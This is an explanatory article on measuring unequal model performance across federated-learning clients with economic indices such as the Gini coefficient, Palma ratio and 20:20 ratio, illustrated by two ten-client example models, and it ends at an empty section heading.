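# Measuring inequality in model losses: the Gini coefficient, Palma ratio, 20:20 ratio and Atkinson measure compared

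## What it means to measure inequality in a model's losses

A machine-learning model seldom works equally well for everyone who depends on it. A speech recogniser may transcribe some accents more accurately than others, and a program that outlines tumours on brain scans may do well for most patients but badly for a few. Since about 2018, researchers have measured such differences with indices that economists devised for incomes, including the Gini coefficient, the 20:20 ratio, the Palma ratio and the Atkinson measure. The formulas can be applied to models unchanged, but the results do not always mean the same thing, because a higher income is better, whereas a higher loss, the quantity most readily available in machine learning, is worse.

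### Losses and clients

A loss is a non-negative number that measures how badly a model does for someone, so lower is better. The model's developers choose a formula that calculates the loss by comparing the model's output with the right answer. For a model that outputs probabilities, a common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. With this formula, probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give losses of 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. A utility, such as accuracy, measures how well a model does for someone, so higher is better.

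The loss on a single example is weak evidence of how well a model serves a hospital or a phone's owner, so researchers average the losses over each participant's examples. A participant, whether a device, a hospital or a user, is called a client. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) defines a device's loss as the plain average over the examples stored on it. By the same definition, a hospital with four scans whose losses are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 has a loss of 0.8.

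The term is standard in federated learning, a way of training one shared model on data that never leave their holders. *FedGA* (Liu, 2025) describes it as a three-step loop: a server sends the current model to selected clients, each client trains it further on private data and returns the result, and the server merges the results into a new shared model. A network may have hundreds to millions of devices. They all end up with the same model, but their data differ, so it suits some better than others.

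Training normally aims for a low average loss over all clients, often weighting each client by its share of the data. Suppose nine clients have 1,000 examples each and a loss of 0.8, and a tenth has 10 examples and a loss of 2.8. The weighted mean is 0.802, so the tenth client's loss barely affects it. If every client counts equally, the mean rises to 1, which reflects the tenth client's loss better but still doesn't show that one client has a loss of 2.8.

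This happens in practice too. Li and colleagues point out that high average accuracy does not guarantee high accuracy on any single device, and their training method cut the variance of accuracy across devices by 45% on average while average accuracy stayed the same. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, give a simpler case from website testing at LinkedIn. Ten users each visit a site once a day, and a new feature doubles the total number of visits. Everyone may now visit twice a day, or some users may visit more than four times as often while others visit less than before. A report that gives only the average effect would be the same in both cases.

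### Two models with the same mean

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models for the same ten clients, each of whom counts once.

| | Losses of the ten clients | Mean | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | nine of 0.8, one of 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Model B | two of 0.2, eight of 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Model A performs badly for one client. If the losses are logarithmic and each question has ten possible answers, that client would do better with blind guessing, which has a loss of 2.30. Model B has no client with a loss that high. It performs unusually well for two clients and a little worse than the mean for the other eight.

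The mean does not settle which model is fairer. Someone who cares most about the worst-off client will choose Model B, whose largest loss is less than half of Model A's. But if the clients voted, Model A would win, because at least seven of the ten have a loss of 0.8 under Model A and 1.2 under Model B, whichever two clients Model B favours. Someone who dislikes favouritism may also lean towards Model A, since it gives nine clients the same loss and the other a higher one, rather than favouring a few.

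### From a list of values to one number

An inequality index is a function that takes a list of values and returns one number, which is larger when the list is more unequal. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, a survey for the economics dictionary *The New Palgrave*, writes the list as x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and the index as I(x). Many functions fit this definition, and they can rank the same two models differently. Model A's losses are more unequal when measured by the largest minus the smallest (2.0, against 1.0 for Model B), but Model B's are more unequal when measured by the largest divided by the smallest (6, against 3.5 for Model A).

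Because it is easy to get either answer, economists decide which requirements an index should satisfy before they look at its results. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) applied many of these requirements to machine learning. Four are common.

Anonymity means that the index does not depend on who has which value. If client 3 rather than client 10 has the loss of 2.8 under Model A, the index stays the same. The index therefore cannot show whether the client with the high loss is a hospital in a poor district or one that merely had bad luck.

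An index is replication invariant if copying the whole population doesn't change it. Such an index gives twenty clients, eighteen with a loss of 0.8 and two with 2.8, the same value as the ten clients of Model A. The average distance from the mean has this property, since it is 0.36 for both populations, but the summed distance rises from 3.6 to 7.2. Saint-Jacques and colleagues want this property because companies gain users, and growth alone should not register as inequality.

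Scale invariance requires an index to stay the same when every loss is multiplied by the same positive number. For example, doubling Model A's losses gives nine losses of 1.6 and one of 5.6, and the index must not change. For website visits, this property makes daily and weekly counts comparable. Logarithmic losses also have units, since switching from natural logarithms to base 2 multiplies every loss by about 1.44.

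The principle of transfers comes from the British economist Hugh Dalton, who argued in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920) that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, as long as the transfer does not reverse their positions. The reduction is greatest when the transfer is half the difference between them, which makes the two equal. In Model A, moving 0.5 of loss from the client with 2.8 to a client with 0.8 leaves them with 2.3 and 1.3, and moving 1.0 leaves both with 1.8. An index that satisfies the principle must not rise after either change. Clients cannot transfer loss directly as they could money, and the closest real equivalent is a round of retraining that lowers one client's loss and raises another's by the same amount.

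The strong version of the principle, used by Dalton and later Cowell, requires the index to fall with every such transfer, while the weak version requires only that it not rise. The average distance from the mean meets only the weak version, because a transfer between two people on the same side of the mean does not change it. Dalton judged it a bad measure for this reason, observing that taxing people slightly above the mean to buy comforts for millionaires would leave it unchanged.

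He also saw that if a series of such transfers turns one list into another, the second list is certain to be more equal under the principle. No such series connects Models A and B, because an equalising transfer can never lower the smallest value in a list or raise the largest. Turning Model A's losses into Model B's would mean lowering the smallest loss from 0.8 to 0.2, and the reverse would mean raising the largest from 1.2 to 2.8. The four requirements therefore don't determine which model's losses are more equal, and any index that ranks the two depends on a further judgement about which differences matter most.

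### Relative and absolute indices

Scale invariance is the easiest of the four properties to dispute. An index that has it is called relative, while an absolute index instead stays the same when the same amount is added to every value. Model A shows the difference.

- Double every loss, and the ratio of largest to smallest stays at 3.5 while the gap grows from 2.0 to 4.0.
- Add 1 to every loss, and the gap stays at 2.0 while the ratio drops to 2.1.

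Cowell's survey classifies the Gini coefficient as a relative measure and the variance as an absolute one. The variance of Model A's losses is 0.36; doubling the losses makes it 1.44, and adding 1 to each leaves it at 0.36. *FairGFL* (2025), which proposes a federated training method, reports an absolute measure of client losses, the variance, and a relative one, the entropy of the clients' shares of the total loss. The entropy is higher when the shares are more even. A method that halved every client's loss would cut the variance to a quarter of its value and leave the entropy unchanged, so it would look fairer only by the variance.

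Neither kind is simply correct. Cowell finds scale invariance attractive when incomes are multiplied only because the currency has changed, and less so when a whole society has grown richer. Dalton rejected it, defining inequality as the welfare that an equal distribution would yield divided by the welfare that the actual one yields. Suppose welfare is the logarithm of income, and two people have incomes of 2 and 8. Equal incomes would be 5 each, so the ratio is ln 5 / ln 4, or 1.16. Doubling both incomes lowers it to ln 10 / ln 8, or 1.11, so on his definition raising all incomes in proportion reduces inequality.

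A similar doubt applies to losses. A model with nine losses of 0.008 and one of 0.028 has the same relative inequality as Model A, yet if the losses are logarithmic, the worst-off client's right answers still get a typical probability of 97%, so it is hard to see much injustice. An absolute index would be close to zero for this model, which seems more appropriate, although its value would depend on the units of the loss.

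Models A and B both have a mean of 1, so dividing an absolute index by the mean to make it relative does not change which model is more unequal. It can change the ranking when the means differ.

*Federated Learning with Relative Fairness* (Nakakita, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) uses "absolute fairness" for a guaranteed minimum performance and "relative fairness" for small disparities between clients. Economists use the terms differently. They call an inequality measure absolute if it stays the same when the same amount is added to every value, and relative if it stays the same when every value is multiplied by the same positive factor.

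### Why machine learning borrowed the indices

Most tests of fairness in machine learning compare groups, such as error rates for women and men, so they require knowing who belongs to which group. Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, note that companies often lack this information or deliberately do not collect it, for privacy or legal reasons, and that guessing it carries its own risks. The information is often missing in medicine too. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026), in *Fairboard*, cite an analysis of 691 medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 95.5% had no reported demographics for the patients used to evaluate them.

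An inequality index needs only the list of values, which can be very long. The Twitter data of Lazovich and colleagues, for example, cover more than 100 million authors. An index can also detect a gap between groups that nobody thought to monitor, such as users with many contacts and users with few. It cannot identify who is worse off, so Saint-Jacques and colleagues offer their method as a complement to group comparisons.

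An inequality index can also rank unfair models, whereas many definitions of fairness are conditions that a model either meets or breaks, and in practice most models break some of them. Speicher and colleagues used an index to determine which of two unfair algorithms is more unfair. In their example, two classifiers each decide on ten people, and a person's benefit is 0 for a wrongful refusal, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for an undeserved approval. The first classifier produces two 0s, six 1s and two 2s, and the second produces three 0s, four 1s and three 2s. Their index, half the squared ratio of standard deviation to mean, is 0.2 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the second is more unfair by this measure.

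*GF-Score* (2026), a paper on the robustness of classifiers, counts that work among the first to connect inequality indices with algorithmic fairness. Others followed with different indices and different data:

- Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, turned to measures of welfare, partly because an inequality index alone can favour a model that leaves almost everyone worse off.
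- Saint-Jacques and colleagues built the Atkinson measure into LinkedIn's product experiments.
- Lazovich and colleagues compared a whole set of indices on the attention that Twitter authors receive.
- Nakakita and colleagues applied the 20:20 ratio, the Palma ratio and an extreme form of the Atkinson measure to client losses.
- Liu uses the Gini coefficient of client accuracies to decide when a federated system should start favouring its weaker clients.
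- Ruffle and colleagues computed seven indices over the per-patient results of 18 brain-tumour models.

### Who the top 10% are

Most of these researchers measured something good to have (benefits, visits, attention or accuracy), so the top 10% are the best-off, as in economics. Nakakita and colleagues measured losses, so in their version of the Palma ratio the top 10% are the worst-off clients, those with the largest losses, and the bottom 40% are the clients for whom the model performs best. Under Model A, the top 10% is the single client with a loss of 2.8.

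The principle of transfers still holds for losses, since evening out a burden is as egalitarian as evening out a benefit. But if an index responds more strongly to one end of the list, switching from benefits to losses changes which people affect it most, and a conclusion drawn from losses can even reverse when utilities are used instead. It is easy to mix the two by accident. Ruffle and colleagues apply the same seven indices to overlap scores, where higher is better, and to boundary errors, where lower is better, and their description of the method includes no step that reverses the errors. If there was none, the top 10% in their Palma ratio are the patients whose tumours were outlined best when the ratio is applied to overlap scores, but worst when it is applied to boundary errors, and both results feed into a single equity ranking.

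## The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient summarizes a graph, the Lorenz curve, as a single number. Lorenz (1905), in *Methods of Measuring the Concentration of Wealth*, proposed the curve to compare the distribution of wealth or income in different years or places. According to Pellegrino (2024), in *The Gini coefficient*, one of Lorenz's examples used Prussian incomes, and the curve for 1901 showed more concentration than the curve for 1892. Another example used ten invented incomes, and its two curves crossed. The curves for models A and B also cross.

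### Drawing the curve for losses

Sort the clients from the smallest loss to the largest. Then, for each fraction p of the clients, counted from the small end, plot the share of the total loss that they bear. If x₁ is the smallest of n losses and xₙ the largest, the height of the curve after i clients is

Lᵢ = (x₁ + … + xᵢ) / (x₁ + … + xₙ).

The Lorenz curve starts with the poorest people when it is drawn for incomes, but with the best-off clients when it is drawn for losses. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) defines the curve this way for model losses, as part of a method for putting confidence bounds on inequality measures.

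If every client had the same loss, the first 30% of clients would account for 30% of the total, and the curve would be a straight diagonal. Otherwise it lies below the diagonal and gets steeper towards the right, because the clients are sorted from smallest loss to largest. Models A and B both have a total loss of 10, so each entry below is a running sum divided by 10.

| Clients counted | Equal losses | Model A | Model B |
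|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Model B's curve is lower at first because its two best-off clients together bear only 4% of the loss. The curves meet at the fifth client, at 0.40. Model A's curve is then lower until the ninth client, after which it rises sharply because Model A's last client alone bears 28% of the loss. If one curve had stayed above the other throughout, it would have shown the more equal distribution, but when curves cross, indices can disagree about which distribution is more equal.

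### Three formulas for the same number

The Gini coefficient measures how far the Lorenz curve falls below the diagonal. It is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal, which is ½. The coefficient is 0 when all losses are equal and approaches 1 when one client among very many bears the entire loss.

We can find the area under Model A's curve by joining the points in the table with straight lines and cutting the region below them into ten strips, each 0.1 wide. The area of a strip is its width times the average of its two edge heights. The ten strips add up to 0.41, which leaves 0.09 between the curve and the diagonal and gives a Gini of 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18. For Model B the strips add up to 0.42, which leaves 0.08 and gives a Gini of 0.16. By this measure, Model A's losses are slightly more unequal.

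There is a way to get the same number without drawing anything. Take every pair of clients, average the absolute differences between their losses, and divide by twice the mean loss μ:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ).

The double sum runs over all ordered pairs, including each client paired with itself, so ten clients make 100 pairs. Under Model A, 18 pairs combine the client whose loss is 2.8 with one of the others, and the losses in each differ by 2.0. The losses in the other 82 pairs are equal. The differences add up to 36, so the average is 0.36 and the Gini is half of that, 0.18. Under Model B, 32 pairs combine a loss of 0.2 with one of 1.2, a difference of 1.0 each, so the average is 0.32 and the Gini is 0.16.

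The third formula multiplies each loss by a weight that depends only on the client's rank i, where rank 1 has the smallest loss:

G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n²μ).

For ten clients the weights are −9, −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. In Model A the first nine clients each have a loss of 0.8 and their weights add up to −9, so they contribute −9 × 0.8 = −7.2. The last client contributes 9 × 2.8 = 25.2. The sum is 18, and the Gini is 18 / 100 = 0.18. In Model B the first two clients contribute −16 × 0.2 = −3.2 and the other eight contribute 16 × 1.2 = 19.2. The sum is 16, and the Gini is again 0.16.

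The formulas agree because the absolute difference between two clients' losses is the larger loss minus the smaller. The client at rank i has the larger loss in i − 1 pairs and the smaller in n − i, so xᵢ enters the total with a net weight of (i − 1) − (n − i) = 2i − n − 1. The double sum includes each pair twice, which cancels the 2 in the denominator. Ties don't affect the result, because two tied clients contribute zero whichever is ranked first.

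The strips under the Lorenz curve have a total area of (L₁ + … + Lₙ − ½) / n. The loss xₖ is included in the running total at rank k and every later rank, n − k + 1 times in all, so L₁ + … + Lₙ = Σₖ (n − k + 1) xₖ / (nμ). Substituting this into G = 1 − 2 × area gives G = (n + 1) / n − 2 Σₖ (n − k + 1) xₖ / (n²μ). Since x₁ + … + xₙ = nμ, the constant (n + 1) / n equals (n + 1)(x₁ + … + xₙ) / (n²μ), and combining the terms gives G = Σₖ (2k − n − 1) xₖ / (n²μ), as before.

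Historians of statistics date the coefficient slightly differently. Ceriani and Verme (2012), in *The origins of the Gini index*, trace it to the Italian statistician Corrado Gini's 1912 book, *Variabilità e mutabilità*, where they find at least 13 formulations of it. Pellegrino finds only the mean difference in that book, and notes that astronomers had already used that measure in work on errors of observation. According to Pellegrino, Gini added the ratio in a 1914 paper, and Gini's collaborator Gaetano Pietra worked out its exact link with the area in 1915.

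In the 1914 paper, whose English translation Giorgi (2005) introduced in *Reasons for a translation*, Gini wanted to compare the concentration of very different quantities, not only incomes. He obtained coefficients of 0.059 for the pulse rates of 263 Native American men and 0.93 for fortunes in Denmark. A high pulse is not a kind of wealth, so Gini was applying the formula to something that is bad to have almost from the start.

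### What a transfer does to the coefficient

The rank formula shows how the Gini responds to a small change. Suppose that retraining takes an amount δ off the loss of the client at rank j and adds it to the loss of a better-off client at rank i, and that the order stays the same. The mean does not change either. The sum in the numerator changes by δ(2i − n − 1) − δ(2j − n − 1), so the Gini falls by

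2δ(j − i) / (n²μ).

This is positive whenever j is above i, so the Gini satisfies the strong version of the principle of transfers. But the formula contains no losses apart from the mean, so for a given δ, all that matters about the two clients is how many ranks apart they are.

In Model A of the worked example, suppose 0.1 of loss moves from the client with 2.8 to a client with 0.8. The recipient now has the largest loss of the nine clients other than the donor, which puts it at rank 9, next to the donor at rank 10. The Gini therefore falls by 2 × 0.1 × 1 / 100 = 0.002. In Model B, moving 0.1 from a client with 1.2 to a client with 0.2 leaves the two at adjacent ranks, 3 and 2, so the Gini again falls by 0.002. The two transfers lower the Gini equally, even though the first helps a client for whom the model is nearly useless and the second helps one who is a little worse off than average.

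Critics often complain that the Gini is too sensitive to the middle of a distribution and not sensitive enough to its ends. They are right about transfers between clients whose losses differ by a fixed amount. Suppose that 60 of 100 clients have losses spread between 0.9 and 1.1, and that the two worst-off have losses of 2.8 and 3.0. Both gaps are 0.2 wide, but moving a small amount of loss across the first spans 59 ranks and across the second only one, so the first transfer lowers the Gini 59 times as much. This should concern anyone who uses the index to look for badly served clients. The complaint does not hold for transfers in general, since for a given δ no transfer lowers the Gini more than one from the worst-off client to the best-off, which spans n − 1 ranks.

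*Higher-order Gini indices* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2025) gives an example from national wealth. Since about 2010, China, Canada and the United Kingdom have had similar Gini coefficients, but the richest 1% and the richest 10% have held larger shares of wealth in China than in the other two countries throughout.

### Changing the weights on the ranks

Han and colleagues also compare randomly drawn people, but allow draws of more than two. Their coefficient of order m is the average range (the largest loss minus the smallest) over all possible draws of m clients, divided by mμ. Orders 2 and 3 both equal the ordinary Gini, because the range of three numbers is always half the sum of their three pairwise differences. From order 4 on, the values generally differ, and extreme losses have more influence as the order rises, because a larger draw is more likely to include an unusual client.

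With ten clients, the ordinary Gini falls by the same amount whether a small amount of loss moves from rank 10 to rank 9 or from rank 6 to rank 5. At order 10, the first move, between the two worst-off clients, counts almost fifty times as much as the second. Model A's coefficient is then 0.130 and Model B's is 0.089, a difference of almost half, compared with an eighth for the ordinary Gini. In the wealth data, China's coefficient of order 10 rises past those of Canada and the United Kingdom and approaches that of the United States. Han and colleagues recommend using the higher orders alongside the ordinary coefficient.

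Higher-order Gini coefficients have a drawback for losses because they give more weight to both ends of the distribution at once. For example, one model may have nine losses of 0.9 and one of 1.9, while another has nine of 1.1 and one of 0.1. Both have a mean of 1 and a Gini coefficient of 0.09. Their coefficients are also equal at every higher order, so no member of the family can distinguish the model that fails one client from the model that favours one.

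The extended Gini family, which Deng and colleagues also describe, uses a parameter ν to treat the two ends of the distribution differently. When ν is a whole number, the index is 1 minus the ratio of the average smallest loss among ν randomly drawn clients to the mean loss. At ν = 2 this gives the ordinary Gini. A larger ν puts more weight on small values, which makes sense for incomes, where small values belong to the poor.

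With losses, the small values belong to the best-off clients, so raising ν has the opposite effect from the one an economist would expect:

| | ν = 1.5 | ν = 2 | ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.137 | 0.180 | 0.198 |
| Model B | 0.084 | 0.160 | 0.288 |

At ν = 3, Model B looks much more unequal than Model A, because three random clients often include one of the two with a loss of 0.2. Someone worried about badly served clients would need a ν between 1 and 2. The general formula allows this, although the description in terms of drawing clients no longer applies.

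I would call both families partial replies to the critics.

They change how much each rank counts, but a client's weight still depends only on its rank. The client in last place has the same weight whether its loss is 1.3 or 13. An index whose weights depend on the losses themselves, such as the Atkinson measure, must be constructed differently.

### Where the formula reaches its limits

The highest possible Gini coefficient depends on the number of clients, n, and occurs when one client bears the whole loss. In that case, 2(n − 1) of the ordered pairs differ by nμ and the rest differ by zero, so the pairwise formula gives (n − 1)/n. This maximum is 0.75 for four clients, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred.

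Gini's 1914 ratio can reach 1 for any number of clients, because it divides by n − 1 where today's formula divides by n. But Pellegrino points out that it fails replication invariance. Duplicating each of Model A's ten clients would lower its score from 0.20 to 0.189, whereas the modern version would stay at 0.18.

Clients with zero loss can raise the Gini coefficient considerably. Gini showed how to correct his ratio when some people have none of the quantity. In today's version, adding v clients with zero loss to n others changes the coefficient from G to 1 − (1 − G) × n/(n + v). If ten new clients join Model A and all have zero loss, the Gini rises from 0.18 to 0.59, although nobody's loss has gone up. In Gini's own example, inheritance in the Australian state of Victoria, the ratio rose from 0.81 to 0.93 once he included the adults who had died and left nothing.

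The formula does not work with negative losses. The losses −1, 0 and 4 have a mean of 1 and a Gini of 1.11, which is above the supposed maximum. The losses −1, 0 and 1 have a mean of zero, so their Gini is undefined because the formula divides by the mean. Logarithmic losses can be negative when a model predicts a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, and assigns the observed value a probability density above 1. Adding a constant to every loss avoids the negative values, but the Gini then depends on an arbitrary choice of constant. Adding 1 to each of Model A's losses, for example, halves its Gini to 0.09. Deng and colleagues therefore restrict the coefficient to non-negative losses with a positive mean, and set it to zero by convention if every loss is zero.

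### An application to accuracy per class

In *Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index in Prompt-Based Classification*, Lin (2026) applied the coefficient to the classes of a task instead of to clients. In prompt-based classification, a pretrained model receives instructions and an item, such as a news story, and its answer is the class whose label gets the highest probability. Lin computed the share of correct answers within each class and then the Gini coefficient of those shares. Lin used fairly old models, two versions of Llama 2 for the text tasks and CLIP for the image tasks.

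Lin also used the Gini to correct the models' answers without retraining the models. A search procedure chose a correction for each class, such as multiplying its probability by 0.2, to minimize the Gini of the class accuracies on a set of labelled examples. Lin then applied the corrections to separate test examples.

| Task | Classes | Mean accuracy, before and after | Gini, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
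| News topics | 4 | 0.75, 0.88 | 0.21, 0.03 |
| Interactions between drugs | 5 | 0.23, 0.37 | 0.67, 0.14 |
| Pictures of objects | 100 | 0.67, 0.69 | 0.18, 0.07 |

A model can have a low Gini even when it does very poorly on one class. On the news task, where the Gini is 0.21, the model got 98% of sports stories right, 97% of business stories and 85% of world news, but only 19% of technology stories. Lin attributes the low coefficient to the best class being only 1.31 times as accurate as the mean. Even a model that gets one of four classes entirely wrong has a Gini of only 0.25 if it is equally accurate on the other three, whereas a model that is right on only one class scores 0.75. Lin cites a common rule of thumb that treats values above 0.4 as strong inequality. By that rule, complete failure on one class in four would not count as strong inequality if the other three were equally accurate.

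Lin compares the Gini with an absolute measure called COBias, the average accuracy gap between pairs of classes. Accuracies of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a Gini of 0.75 and an average gap of 0.50, while accuracies of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a lower Gini, 0.50, but a larger gap, 0.67. For the news task, the average gap was 0.42, which reflects the trouble with technology stories better than the Gini of 0.21 does.

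After the correction, accuracy rose to 85% on technology stories but fell from 97% to 85% on business stories. On the drug task, the weakest class rose from 0% to 30%, but the strongest fell from 87% to 45%, a loss that the improved Gini does not show. The choice of index seems to have mattered little. When Lin repeated the news experiment with the average gap as the target, every class was within one percentage point of its earlier result, and the Gini was again 0.03.

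## The 20:20 ratio and the Palma ratio

The 20:20 ratio and the Palma ratio compare only the two ends of the sorted list of client losses, whereas the Gini coefficient uses every client's loss. This makes the ratios easier to explain, but their values can depend heavily on where the cutoffs are set.

The 20:20 ratio is the total loss of the fifth of clients with the largest losses, divided by the total loss of the fifth with the smallest. It is 1 if all losses are equal. The Palma ratio is the total loss of the tenth with the largest losses, divided by the total loss of the 40% with the smallest. The second group is four times as large as the first, so the ratio is 0.25 if all losses are equal. Neither ratio has an upper limit.

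| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Two largest losses | 0.8 + 2.8 = 3.6 | 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 |
| Two smallest losses | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| **20:20 ratio** | 2.25 | 6 |
| Largest loss | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Four smallest losses | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.8 |
| **Palma ratio** | 0.875 | 0.43 |

Model B looks far more unequal by the 20:20 ratio, but Model A looks twice as unequal by the Palma ratio. In Model A, the Palma ratio's top tenth contains only the badly served client, while the 20:20 ratio's top fifth also includes a client whose loss is only 0.8. In Model B, the 20:20 ratio's bottom fifth contains only the two favoured clients, while the Palma ratio's bottom 40% also includes two ordinary ones.

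Each ratio depends on just two points of the Lorenz curve. If L(p) is the height of the curve at fraction p, the 20:20 ratio is (1 − L(0.8)) / L(0.2) and the Palma ratio is (1 − L(0.9)) / L(0.4). For Model A, the ratios are 0.36 / 0.16 and 0.28 / 0.32, as before.

Lazovich and colleagues distinguish ratios of this kind, which they call share ratios, from percentile ratios, which compare two single values. The 80/20 percentile ratio divides the loss at the 80th percentile by the loss at the 20th. Both losses are 0.8 in Model A, so the ratio is 1, the same as for perfect equality. The 90/10 ratio is also 1, because nine of the ten clients have a loss of 0.8.

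### Why 10% and 40%?

The Palma ratio's unusual fractions come from a pattern in national incomes. *Globalizing Inequality* (Palma, 2006) compared 109 countries by dividing each population into deciles, or tenths, from poorest to richest. Deciles 5 to 9 received 52% of national income on average, and this share varied little between countries. Its standard deviation was 7% of its mean, compared with 26% for the richest decile's share and 27% for the poorest four deciles' share.

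The top two deciles differed especially in how much their shares varied between countries. The ninth decile's share ranged only from 12.6% in India to 18.8% in South Africa, while the tenth's ranged from 18.2% in Slovakia to 50.8% in Paraguay. A ratio based on the top fifth combines these two groups.

Palma (2014), in *Has the Income Share of the Middle and Upper-middle Been Stable*, says the ratio was proposed in a 2011 article. Cobham and Sumner (2013), in *Is It All About the Tails?*, argued for its use in policy. They checked the pattern in 79 countries around 1990 and again around 2010. The middle half's share ranged from 30.7% in Namibia to 56.3% in Guinea, but eight in ten observations lay between 45% and 55%.

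If the middle half always received exactly half of all income, ignoring it would lose very little information. The shares of the top tenth (t) and the bottom 40% (b) would then add up to 0.5, so the Palma ratio P = t / b would determine both:

t = P / (2(1 + P)) and b = 1 / (2(1 + P)).

A ratio of 1.5, for example, would mean that the top tenth had 30% of income and the bottom 40% had 20%.

Cobham and Sumner also found that these two shares explained about 98% of the variation in the Gini across their observations. They concluded that the Gini and the Palma ratio contain much the same information about incomes, but that the Palma ratio is easier to understand and makes it clearer whose incomes are being compared. They caution that the close fit may partly result from how the World Bank estimates Gini coefficients from grouped data.

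The pattern does not always hold, even for incomes. Cobham and Sumner themselves note that the income share of the middle three fifths of American families fell from 53.2% in 1968 to 45.7% in 2011. Milanovic (2015), in *Why I am still not excited by the Palma index*, objects to basing a general measure on a regularity that may not last, and asks whether economists would have to redraw the groups whenever a different part of the distribution became stable.

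Corvalan (2025), in *A Political Economy Definition of the Middle Class*, used data on every percentile in 215 countries to look for the half of the population whose income share does not rise or fall with the Gini. He found it between the 48th and 98th percentiles, not between Palma's 40th and 90th. Palma's test was slightly different, because he looked for the share that varies least.

### Do losses have a stable middle?

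Nobody seems to have found a similar regularity in model losses. Nakakita and colleagues apply the Palma ratio to client losses. They present it as one of several common measures from welfare economics and offer no evidence that the middle half of clients bears a stable share of the total loss.

The usual explanations for the income pattern don't carry over easily to model losses. Milanovic points out that incomes have a long upper tail, which normally puts the mean in the seventh decile. A group keeps a constant share of income if its average income grows at the same rate as the national mean, and the deciles around the seventh come close to growing at that rate. The mean loss, by contrast, can lie almost anywhere in the ranking. It falls between the ninth and tenth clients in Model A and between the second and third in Model B.

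A second explanation is geometric. Cobham, Schlögl and Sumner (2015), in *Inequality and the Tails*, consider a population in which each decile receives g times as much as the one below it. The share of deciles 5 to 9 is then g⁴ / (g⁵ + 1). This is 50% when g is 1, peaks at about 61% when g is 1.32, and is still 48% when g is 2. Over the same range, the top decile's share rises from 10% to 50%. We should therefore expect a fairly stable middle share if incomes rise by a roughly constant factor from one decile to the next.

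Client losses might follow this pattern if the model's performance worsened smoothly from client to client, but they may not if the clients fall into distinct groups, such as hospitals with two types of scanner. The middle half, clients 5 to 9, accounts for 40% of the total loss in Model A and 60% in Model B. These examples are invented, so they don't show what is typical, but both are plausible.

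When the middle clients' share of the total loss is not stable, the Palma ratio can miss large changes in the distribution. Suppose the losses of clients 5 to 9 in Model A all rise from 0.8 to 2.8. Six of the ten clients now have the loss that only the worst-off client had before, and the mean loss has doubled. The Palma ratio is still 2.8 / 3.2 = 0.875, while the Gini rises from 0.18 to 0.24 and the 20:20 ratio from 2.25 to 3.5.

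Cobham and colleagues argue that even if the income pattern disappeared, the ratio would remain a meaningful measure of concentration that makes clear which people it compares. This defence also applies to losses, but it is weaker than the original one. It justifies using the Palma ratio when a developer wants to compare the worst-off tenth with the best-off 40%, but it doesn't justify choosing those fractions over, say, 5% and 50%. It would help to report the middle half's share too. A developer with losses from hundreds of models could also repeat Corvalan's test on them and use the results to choose the fractions.

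### Transfers that the ratios ignore

Both ratios satisfy the weak version of the principle of transfers. An equalising transfer cannot raise the numerator (the total borne by the highest fifth or tenth) or lower the denominator (the total borne by the lowest fifth or 40%), so neither ratio can rise.

Either ratio can stay the same, however, because a transfer within a group leaves that group's total unchanged. The groups are the lowest fifth, the middle 60% and the highest fifth for the 20:20 ratio, and the lowest 40%, the next 50% and the highest tenth for the Palma ratio. Two transfers in the worked example show how much this matters.

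| Transfer | 20:20 ratio | Palma ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: 1.0 of loss from the client with 2.8 to one with 0.8 | 2.25, unchanged | from 0.875 to 0.56 |
| Model B: 0.5 of loss from a client with 1.2 to one with 0.2 | from 6 to 2.67 | 0.43, unchanged |

The first transfer greatly helps Model A's worst-off client, but the two clients, now at 1.8 each, make up the top fifth, and their total is still 3.6. The second transfer makes two of Model B's clients equal at 0.7. Both are among the four best-off, so the Palma ratio does not change. The Gini falls in both cases.

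Cobham and colleagues acknowledge that moving income from someone at the 89th percentile to someone at the 41st does not lower the Palma ratio. They describe this as a violation of the principle of transfers, although it violates only the strong version. Milanovic considers any measure of inequality disqualified if it is insensitive to changes within the groups.

For losses, the most worrying limitation is probably that neither ratio reflects how losses are distributed within the top group, and this gets worse as the number of clients grows. In a population of 100, the top tenth has ten members. All ten might have a loss of 2.8, or nine might have 1.5 and one might have 14.5. Both sets total 28, so each ratio is the same in the two cases if the other 90 losses are unchanged and none is above 1.5. To find a single disastrous failure, it is better to look at the largest loss directly.

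### The relative unfairness index

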